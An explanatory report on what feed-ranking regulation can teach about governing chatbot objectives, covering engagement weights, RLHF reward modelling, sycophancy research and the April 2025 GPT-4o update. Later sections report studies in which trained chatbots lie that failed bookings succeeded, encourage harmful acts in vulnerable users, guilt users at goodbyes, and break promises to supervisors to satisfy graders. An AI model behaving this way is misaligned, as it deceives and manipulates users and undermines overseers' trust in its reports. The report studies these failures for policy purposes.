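# Lessons from recommender regulation for governing the objectives of AI assistants and companions

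## Feeds, chatbots and the rules written for feeds

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, such as posts in a social media feed or the next video on YouTube. Social media companies typically tune their feeds to users' reactions, such as clicks, likes and replies. Lawmakers in the European Union, China and several US states have written rules for those feeds. Chatbots raise a related problem because developers train them partly on user reactions, such as thumbs-up ratings, and some chatbots flatter their users or hold their attention as a result. Many of the chatbot bills now before US legislatures reuse ideas from the rules for feeds, and researchers disagree about how many of those ideas make sense for chatbots.

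### How a feed ranks posts

A large platform has far too many posts to score each one for each user. As Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe it, the software works in two stages: it retrieves a set of candidates from the whole catalogue, then ranks the candidates with a scoring model. The ranking stage starts from predictions. For every candidate post, machine-learned models estimate the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total:

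score = sum over all actions i of w_i × P(action_i)

The probabilities come from data on users' past behavior. People at the company choose the weights (the w_i), which set how much a reply counts relative to a like.

In spring 2023, Twitter, now X, published the weights its ranking algorithm gave to likes, retweets and replies. No major platform had done so before, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that drew an answer from the tweet's author was worth 75.

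A made-up example shows how these weights can change the ranking of the same posts for the same user. Suppose the user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, and a 4% chance of liking post B and a 3% chance of replying. If a like is weighted at 0.5 and a reply at 27, post A scores 0.32 and post B scores 0.83, so B ranks first. If the reply weight is cut to 1, A ranks first, with 0.06 to B's 0.05.

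The weights also change. Narayanan noted that Twitter kept them in a separate file because its engineers adjusted them so often, and that the file had already changed once since the release. That may be why *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) puts a reply at up to 27 times a like, half the ratio in the NYU reading. X released its ranking code again in January 2026 and promised new versions every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of a later version, counts about sixty predicted actions and puts a reply at ten times a like. It is a weak source for exact values, but it describes the same formula as in 2023.

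### Engagement as a proxy

Engagement means measured user activity, such as clicks, time spent, messages sent and return visits. Engagement optimization means tuning a system to increase that activity. Platforms have changed what they measure. YouTube moved from counting clicks to counting watch time in about 2011 and 2012, and Gamba and colleagues found two explanations for the switch, which can both be true. The first is that clicks had rewarded misleading thumbnails, so watch time looked like a better sign that viewers had found something worth watching. The second is that watch time converts directly into advertising revenue.

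Either measure is a proxy, because the company cannot directly observe whether a user is glad to have seen a post. *Fixing the Feeds* (Cooper and Arnao, 2025) argues that a comment or a share does not necessarily reveal what a person wants, since people comment out of anger, or keep scrolling on impulse and regret it later.

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the ten most recent from accounts that person followed. Participants rated the tweets in shuffled order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The algorithm's picks expressed more anger than the chronological tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility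 towards the other political side (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (by 0.17).

What users said they wanted was less clear-cut. They rated the algorithm's picks slightly higher than the chronological ones across all tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but lower among political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, yet it barely improved stated satisfaction overall and reduced it for political tweets. Engagement was therefore an imperfect proxy for what users said they wanted, though not a useless one.

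Ranking by what users say they want also has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted about twenty tweets per person by that person's own ratings, anger and partisanship fell, but largely because tweets from the other political side dropped out. Hostility towards that side barely changed. The study is limited by its small pool of tweets, its snapshot design, and participants who were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

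Epstein and colleagues also studied this gap in autumn 2024, with 715 American users of X. They compared the values people professed, such as caring, tradition or achievement, with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well (an average correlation of 0.30). Among those posts, the ones the algorithm was more likely to promote ran slightly against their values (−0.15). This may be partly because people often reply to argue, and the formula ranks a post much higher if the user is likely to reply. Epstein and colleagues have not yet tested this explanation causally. In their replication, the mismatch held for Democrats but not for Republicans.

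Like feeds, chatbots produce user feedback signals, such as a thumbs-up, a long conversation or a return visit. These signals can enter training, for instance through a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score a chatbot's answers. A user may give a thumbs-up because an answer was right or because it was flattering. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

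### The rules written for feeds

The fullest set of rules is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. Some of its duties apply to all online platforms except those run by small firms. The heavier duties apply only to "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Seven articles matter most for recommender systems.

| DSA article | Applies to | Duty |
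|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms | State the main ranking parameters in plain language in the terms and conditions, along with any options users have to change them |
| 28 | Online platforms open to minors | Take proportionate measures for minors' privacy, safety and security; show minors no ads based on profiling |
| 34 | Very large services | Assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks from the design of recommender systems |
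| 35 | Very large services | Mitigate those risks, for example by testing and adapting recommender systems |
| 37 | Very large services | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year |
| 38 | Very large services | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling |
| 40 | Very large services | Give regulators, and researchers whom regulators have vetted, access to data |

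Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to predict things about a person, such as interests or behaviour. The EU requires companies to explain their ranking, offer an alternative to it, and look for the harm it does. None of the seven articles sets a weight in the ranking formula or forbids platforms from optimizing for engagement. Article 35 comes closest to regulating the objective itself, because a company that finds a risk in its ranking may have to change the ranking.

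American states have concentrated on children. New York and California both passed laws in 2024 against "addictive feeds" for minors, defined roughly as feeds that select or order posts using information about the user or the user's device. The law professor Gaia Bernstein explains in *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media* that New York's law bars platforms from showing such feeds to minors, or sending them notifications at night, without parental consent. These laws regulate the data that goes into the ranking, so a feed that shows a child the newest posts from accounts the child follows is generally lawful, however absorbing the posts are. Cooper and Arnao object to this approach because chronological feeds can expose users to more abuse and reward accounts that post constantly. They want lawmakers to push platforms to optimize instead for "long-term user value",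 meaning what users want when they stop to think about it.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022 and go further on paper than the American or European ones. They forbid providers from using algorithms that induce addiction or excessive spending, and require them to let users turn off algorithmic recommendations or choose a version that isn't based on their personal characteristics. They also give providers separate duties towards minors.

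### Assistants and companions

An AI assistant is a general-purpose chatbot that people use mainly for tasks and information. An AI companion is a chatbot designed for, or capable of, a continuing social or emotional relationship with a user; Replika and the characters on Character.AI are the usual examples. Much of the dispute is over the words "capable of", since people also form attachments to assistants. *Friend or Tool*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a cooler tone in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company partly restored the earlier model within 24 hours.

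Writers disagree about which chatbots count as companions and which ones the law should cover. In *Governing AI Companionship*, Wu (2026) counts ChatGPT as a companion alongside Character.AI. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the technology policy think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) counts ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude among the products not designed as companions. Ambrose complains that loosely drafted bills against emotional dependency also cover customer-service bots. Bernstein wants the law to cover any bot with human-like design features, whichever platform hosts it.

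The evidence favours a test based on what a product does rather than how the law classifies it. A teenager who confides in a general assistant every night faces much the same risk as one who uses a companion app, while a shop's returns bot poses almost none. Such a test is harder to write into a statute, though, because one person may use an assistant for spreadsheets while another confides in the same assistant.

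### The argument over the analogy

Bernstein argues for borrowing from social media law mainly because of timing. By the time the harms of social media were obvious, she argues, companies had built their businesses on engagement and children had built their social lives on the platforms. In 2025 companion companies had not yet settled on a business model, so regulation could still influence which one they chose. She lists five approaches that states had tried on social media and could reuse: duties of care or loyalty, limits on addictive features, risk assessments and audits, minimum ages, and parental controls. Some need almost no change. For example, a limit on notifications works as well against a bot that keeps messaging a child as against an app that does. Others need new provisions, such as limits on manipulative praise or on a bot's declarations of friendship. Bernstein (2026), in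 *From bans to recalls*, moved towards a public health framing for companion bots.

Appel (2024), in *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, compares generative AI and social media on 21 features and finds that 12 are the same for both. For example, both record what users do, personalize over time, moderate content and make decisions in ways that are hard to see from outside. Among the nine differences, a chatbot is the user's conversation partner, and it usually gives one answer, whereas a feed scrolls endlessly. Appel concludes that for regulation these are mostly differences of degree, and recommends transparency, researcher access and independent oversight. However, the comparison is about content moderation, and two systems can face the same disputes over what they may show but still need different rules for what they optimize. The comparison therefore supports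 Appel's transparency proposals more strongly than it supports any rule about objectives.

One difference Appel recorded has since narrowed. In 2024, social media companies relied on advertising, while the leading AI companies tended to rely on subscriptions. Belli (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that OpenAI now shows ads to some ChatGPT users. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine learning ethics team, sees the history of feeds as a warning about incentives and about trusting companies to test their own products.

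Wu sorts the lessons by problem. For harmful content, Wu finds that age restrictions and notice-and-takedown (removing material once someone reports it) apply to companions, as far as technology allows them to be enforced. For addictive design, Wu expects antitrust measures and lawsuits to help but is unsure what effect legislation would have. Social media law does not cover two other problems, the social power that companion companies may accumulate and the effects on society if artificial companionship becomes common.

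Ambrose argues against extending social media rules to chatbots. States had introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills by August 2026, and Ambrose thinks many simply copy measures that had already failed on social media. Ambrose argues that age checks make adults hand over personal data, that users click past warning labels, and that vague duties to prevent "harm" lead companies to block useful material on topics such as mental health or sexuality. Ambrose also says that research does not support claims of "addiction", and that people like what critics want to restrict, citing the many Facebook and Instagram users who preferred algorithmic feeds when Meta let them switch to chronological ones in 2023.

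Much of this argument is about the rules themselves and would hold even if feeds and chatbots were identical. If users ignore warning labels everywhere, labels are a poor tool for both. Ambrose also accepts some borrowing. The report recommends that chatbots disclose paid content, as search engines and influencers already must, and it supports parental controls over streaks and rewards. The appeal to user preference is weaker because it relies on users staying with a feed, and Milli and colleagues found that users' behaviour can differ from what they say they want. Their data give Ambrose some support, since users rated the algorithm's picks slightly above the chronological ones overall. But users rated its political picks lower, which an average over a whole feed can hide.

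Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Introducing a Non-Personified Chatbot Default Setting as a Safety Guardrail for Minors* takes a position in between, arguing that lawmakers should learn from social media but that the same approach will not be enough. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) also compares chatbots with social media, and describes a choice between the risk of acting late, as happened with social media, and the risk of acting on untested ideas. How well a rule written for feeds transfers to chatbots depends on which property of a feed it relies on.

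Many of the rules for feeds rely on a feed selecting posts that other people wrote. Without profiling, a platform can still sort those posts by date. Article 38, the state laws on addictive feeds and the baseline that Milli and colleagues used all depend on this. A chatbot writes its own text, so there is no chronological version of its answers. A company can switch off the chatbot's memory of a user, but the underlying model may be just as likely to flatter a user it has no information about. Takedown rules suit a post that stays up for others to find, or a character published on a companion platform, but they do little about a reply that one person has already read. Authorship also affects liability, because the legal immunity that protects platforms from claims over users' posts may not cover text that a company's own model produces. Wu thinks that courts or regulators will have to settle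 this.

Feeds and chatbots also apply their objectives at different times. An engineer can change a feed's weights in an afternoon, and the next refresh will use the new ones. A chatbot's training objective, the quantity that its training increases, shapes the model before release. The resulting tendency to flatter is spread across the model's parameters, so no single line in a file controls it. A developer can change the tone quickly by adding standing instructions, offering a choice of "personalities" or bringing back an older model, as OpenAI did in 2025. Changing the tendency itself takes further training, followed by tests of whether the training worked. A regulator who orders a platform to lower the weight on replies can check the configuration file, but checking an order to make a chatbot less sycophantic requires a behavioural test or access to the training process.

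Still, feeds are harder to control than their formulas suggest. Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, but the Knight First Amendment Institute piece warned against reading that as two to four times the reach, because reach also depends on how users respond and on what the system learns from their responses. Outcomes are hard to predict for both feeds and chatbots, but a feed's instructions are easy to change, while a chatbot's are not.

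Chats are also more private than feeds. Milli and colleagues, and later Epstein and colleagues, studied Twitter's ranking without the company's help by asking volunteers to install a browser extension. This worked because the posts were public and many people's feeds drew on the same pool of them. Belli notes that only the user and the company see a chat, so outside auditors have to ask people to donate their conversations, which is slow and yields a self-selected sample. Parents have a similar problem. Bernstein observes that a child's social media use involves other people, who may notice that something is wrong, while a child can talk to a bot entirely alone. Chats also reveal more than a record of likes, because people tell chatbots things that a feed has to infer.

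Outside research on feeds has depended on access that platforms can withdraw. Milli and colleagues collected chronological tweets for their study through Twitter's data interface in February 2023, and Twitter ended free academic access to that interface the same year. Meta shut down CrowdTangle, its tool for monitoring public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in 2024. Article 40 of the DSA legally requires very large platforms to give researchers such access. A similar requirement for chatbots would have to cover private conversations, some of which contain things the user has told nobody else.

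## How user feedback shapes what a chatbot is trained to do

Developers build a chatbot's training objective in several stages, and users' reactions can enter at more than one of them. Some reactions change the model itself, while others only determine which version people get.

### The training loop

Developers start with a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next word in a very large body of text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then fine-tunes that model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, and the training software rates them using a set of reward signals and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. When choosing the signals, OpenAI considers, among other things, whether answers are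 correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

Software can check some answers automatically, such as the solution to a maths problem. Most conversation allows no such check, so developers ask people to compare answers instead. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many thousands of these choices the developer fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

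P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that annotators will split evenly. If A scores one point higher, the formula predicts that 73% will pick A, and if A scores three points higher, that 95% will. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

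The formula records which answer people chose but not why. If annotators lean towards answers that agree with the user, agreement earns a higher score, whatever their reasons. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace this path mathematically from biased comparisons to a biased reward and then to a more sycophantic chatbot. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the name for the whole procedure.)

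In the last step the developer trains the chatbot to raise its score. With no limit on how far it could change, the chatbot might drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of the chatbot saved before this stage:

maximize: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this objective x is a prompt, y is an answer, π is the chatbot in training and π_ref is the reference model. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. It is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets the price of moving. The objective has an exact solution:

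π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Training thus multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Real training algorithms only approximate this. Shapira and colleagues define β as the inverse of the β used here, so in their paper a larger value means stronger pressure to raise the score.

### A worked example

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. One possible answer points out the flaw and another praises the plan. The developer has two scores for each answer, one for expert preference and one for the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. The honest answer scores 0.70 for expert preference and 0.60 for a thumbs-up, while the flattering answer scores 0.62 and 0.90. These invented numbers illustrate a common situation in which experts mildly prefer candour and users strongly prefer praise.

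If the developer gives thumbs-up a weight of w and expert preference the remaining 1 − w, the combined scores are:

honest: 0.70 × (1 − w) + 0.60 × w = 0.70 − 0.10w

flattering: 0.62 × (1 − w) + 0.90 × w = 0.62 + 0.28w

The two scores are equal when 0.08 = 0.38w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds about 0.21. To turn scores into behaviour, suppose also that the reference model was equally likely to give either answer and that β is 0.05.

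| Weight on thumbs-up | Honest score | Flattering score | Chance of honest answer | Chance of flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.620 | 83% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0.690 | 0.648 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.670 | 0.704 | 34% | 66% |

A feed sorts its posts, so a change in weights matters only when it changes their order. A chatbot picks its answer at random according to the probabilities, so the thumbs-up signal can make flattery more common well before the flattering answer outscores the honest one. At a weight of 0.1, the honest answer still scores higher, but flattery is nearly twice as common as with no thumbs-up signal.

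The outcome also depends on the strength of the penalty, β, and on how often the reference model flattered before training. With w at 0.3 and β at 0.01, the chatbot flatters 97% of the time. Raising β to 0.5 lowers that to 52%, because the penalty holds the chatbot close to the even odds it started with. If the reference model flattered 10% of the time rather than 50%, training with w at 0.3 and β at 0.05 would raise that to about 18%. Predicting a chatbot's behaviour from its published weights would therefore also require knowing β and the reference model's rate of flattery.

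The general result in Shapira and colleagues has the same structure. When training pressure is weak, a model agrees more with users' false beliefs if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong pressure, agreement can rise even when the average favours correction, because a few agreeing answers score extremely high. In their computational experiments the reward often favoured agreement, and behaviour shifted in the direction the reward favoured in every configuration they tried.

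### Where user data enters

The example puts user data into the reward, but it can also come in later.

| Where it enters | Typical user data | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, heart reactions, requests for a new reply, continued chatting | The model's parameters |
| The choice among drafts | The same data, used to fit a reward model that picks one of several draft replies | The reply the user sees, but not the model's parameters |
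| The launch decision | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage and retention (the share of users who come back) | Which trained version the company releases |
| The text placed before a conversation | Stored memories, user profiles, complaints that prompt new instructions | How the same model answers |

Launch decisions usually involve A/B tests, in which a company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions and compares the results. OpenAI tests candidate versions on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. A company that trains ten versions and releases the one with the best user retention has optimized for retention, even if no reward signal includes it. Choosing among ten versions is much weaker optimization than training, which compares vast numbers of answers. But the effect can build up over successive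 releases, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

The text placed before a conversation includes the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, and may also include facts about the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how much such facts affect a model's tendency to agree with the user. The researchers, most of them at Meta, sent 14 models 3,298 messages written as if from users with particular invented personas and designed to draw agreement. They counted only inappropriate agreement, where the user's claim called for correction or qualification. Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points.

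An earlier conversation with a different persona also raised flattery, but a long stretch of neutral analytical text lowered it slightly, so the length of the added text does not explain the effect. Nobody retrained the models between conditions, so a developer could remove every user rating from training and still see more flattery after adding a memory feature.

### What annotators reward

Early research looked for the cause of sycophancy in the comparisons annotators make. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five gave warmer feedback on a text when the user said they liked it or had written it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

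Sharma and colleagues tested whether human preferences encouraged this, using 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's stated views. A statistical model then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from these labels, with 71.3% accuracy on pairs not used to fit it. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no single feature shifted the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers.

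In the same study, Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on a mix of human and AI judgements. They used 266 common misconceptions, each with a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. The reward model scored the agreeing answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still won 45% of the time. The 45% figure is better evidence of a bias toward agreement, because a bare correction is less helpful as well as less flattering and could score lower for either reason.

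Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning against a reward model, but using the same reward model to pick the best of several drafts reduced other kinds. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training stages had probably contributed.

In 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used three datasets, including the one Sharma's team had used, to check whether the preferred answer in each pair was more agreeable than the other. It was more agreeable more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right and agreeing was correct.

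The datasets differed most when users were wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on competing models' answers, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points. In the Anthropic data, where crowdworkers played users, it was 3.4. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values, it was slightly negative. The three projects used different prompts and models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of who was judging. But it suggests that developers can reduce the pull towards flattery by choosing their annotators and instructions carefully, and that they lose some of that control when they rely on ordinary users' ratings.

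Many developers now have a language model grade answers against written criteria. Like human judges, criteria such as "supportive" or "empathetic" can reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with such criteria either emphasized or suppressed. Emphasizing them raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. The researchers had chosen criteria likely to cause trouble, and criteria picked at random sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

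Lawmakers have mostly heard the simpler explanation of sycophancy. In July 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119*, an analysis of a then-pending bill on children's safety with companion chatbots, attributed sycophancy to the stage at which developers use human feedback to make models helpful. Research supports this as one cause among several. A law that restricted only human ratings would not cover automated judges or stored user profiles.

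### Training on users' own reactions

Annotators usually judge conversations they have no stake in, while a user who rates an answer is often the person it flattered. Users may also give feedback unintentionally by staying in the conversation.

Developers of companion chatbots were among the early users of this kind of data. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) mentions XiaoIce as a companion chatbot explicitly optimized for engagement by its developers. The most detailed early account is *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. The company labelled each past reply by what the user did next. For example, a reply counted as engaging if the user kept chatting, or if the user did not ask the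 chatbot to try again. Chai trained a reward model on these labels. At each turn, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest. The company did not change the chatbot's own parameters.

In live tests, this made conversations up to 70% longer. A separate 30-day test compared labels, with at least 10,000 new users in each group, and found that the best label for long conversations was not the best for retention.

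| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A rule aimed only at time spent would miss part of what brings users back. Irvine and colleagues judged success by conversation length, requests for new replies, star ratings and retention, none of which measures whether users were better off. Their paper reads like a draft, with a few results still marked "X", but its main findings come from large randomized tests.

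*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) points out that companion companies earn more from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases when users stay longer. The study found manipulative replies, such as appeals to guilt, after 37% of goodbyes across six popular companion apps. It did not examine how the apps' models were trained, so the replies might come from training on engagement, from instructions, or from imitation of fictional characters.

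Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when user ratings change a model's parameters. They used a language model to simulate the users, since exposing real people to the results would have raised ethical problems. The simulated users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on those ratings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one scenario, the chatbot's booking tool always failed, and simulated users gave bad ratings when they heard about the error. The chatbot began telling them that the booking had succeeded.

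In another scenario, users asked a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. The researchers made just 2% of them "gameable", meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging them to do something harmful. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while still giving the others sensible advice, because that combination earned the most reward. It did so even when the users' descriptions did not call them gullible.

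The obvious remedies only partly worked. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy scenario, even when it made up three-quarters of the training set. Using a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the false booking confirmations, but the chatbot then started talking users out of booking. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration.

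Experiments by Williams and colleagues show that training on user feedback can lead a model to manipulate a small group of users without anyone intending it, and that an average over all users can hide this. The experiments do not show how often real training on user ratings produces manipulation, because Williams and colleagues tested no model larger than 27 billion parameters and concede that some of their simulated feedback was unrealistic.

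In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Meta researchers trained a version of the Meta AI chatbot to attract heart reactions and tested it on real users. Users leave hearts on about 0.1% of messages, and the researchers chose them partly because they correlated with retention. When the share of a new user's reactions that were hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up ratings, the figure was 5%. These correlations don't establish that hearts cause retention, because people who already liked the product may have left more of them.

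The researchers fitted a reward model to a million examples and used it to train a chatbot built on Llama 3 70B. They tried the same two weights as in the worked example, 0.1 and 0.3, but kept the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed instead of lowering them to compensate.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
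| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Safety scores fell. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot began saying goodbye when nobody was leaving (the "bye" column). It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training a chatbot for user approval can therefore shorten conversations, and a law that treats every user feedback signal as engagement optimization would misdescribe this case.

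Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was good at predicting how users would react to new versions of the chatbot. Across ten earlier versions, its scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions when real users tried them. They propose using it to block releases that users would like less, alongside checks for accuracy and safety. They include these checks because the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes gave lower scores to appropriate refusals.

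### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users and, by OpenAI's own account, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

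The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its post-mortem, OpenAI concluded that the changes together had probably weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This corresponds to raising w in the worked example.

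User data also affected the decision to launch. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, so the company had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results, and it chose to launch. The A/B test was not an independent check on the thumbs-up reward, because both depended on what users liked in the short term.

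By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. The company could act this fast because it still had an older version to return to. If the flattery had built up gradually over many releases, there would have been no obvious version to restore.

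OpenAI's explanation is credible, since the company admits to an error of judgement, but it is an early assessment of its own product. In it, OpenAI does not separate the effect of the thumbs-up signal from that of the other changes, or say how much weight the signal had. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. In its first statement, it had also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. How much that helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. If it treats continued use as a sign of satisfaction, it will be optimizing for retention.

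### Models that respond to their grader

In all these cases, training made particular habits more common, such as giving praise or saying goodbye. Training might also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and supplying it, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developer intends, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

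Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The team, from OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and papers. In one copy's texts, graders reward finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the study, defines the "grader gap" as the difference between the two copies in how often they show a given behaviour. A model that ignores its grader would have a gap near zero or negative.

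The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then faced a task it could not finish without that tool. Among late versions, the copy that had read that graders reward finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that had read that graders reward honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 coding tests, the models also became more likely on average to side with the grader on style, though the increase varied by test. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers instead, with no grader involved, the results changed much less.

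To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models, one to favour the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short coding tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model favoured.

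The study used graders who judged coding and honesty tasks, not ratings from users. The researchers note that a model may reason about its grader in such tasks but fall back on simpler habits in ordinary chat. The finding still matters for chatbots whose reward includes user approval. A reward-seeking chatbot would look for whatever wins the user's approval, including methods that never came up in training. Training it out of one form of flattery might teach it only that graders penalize that form.

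### What is known about today's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Meta published unusually specific accounts of user signals. OpenAI confirmed that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had entered the reward for a ChatGPT model and that A/B test results had influenced the model's release. Meta published the weights it tried for user signals, along with the results and side effects. Both accounts concern models that have since been replaced, so neither shows what the leading models of late 2026 learn from their users.

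These accounts also leave gaps about the period they cover. OpenAI did not disclose the weights of its reward signals. It listed usage patterns among its A/B test metrics without saying which patterns, or how it would weigh a rise in usage against a fall in accuracy. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to revise how it uses feedback, not to stop using it, and it did not say in either statement whether the thumbs-up reward returned in a later model. Meta's paper describes an experiment on live users but does not specify which version, if any, became standard.

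For newer models, there is some evidence about graders in general. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The figure does not show what the graders rewarded or whether any reward came from users.

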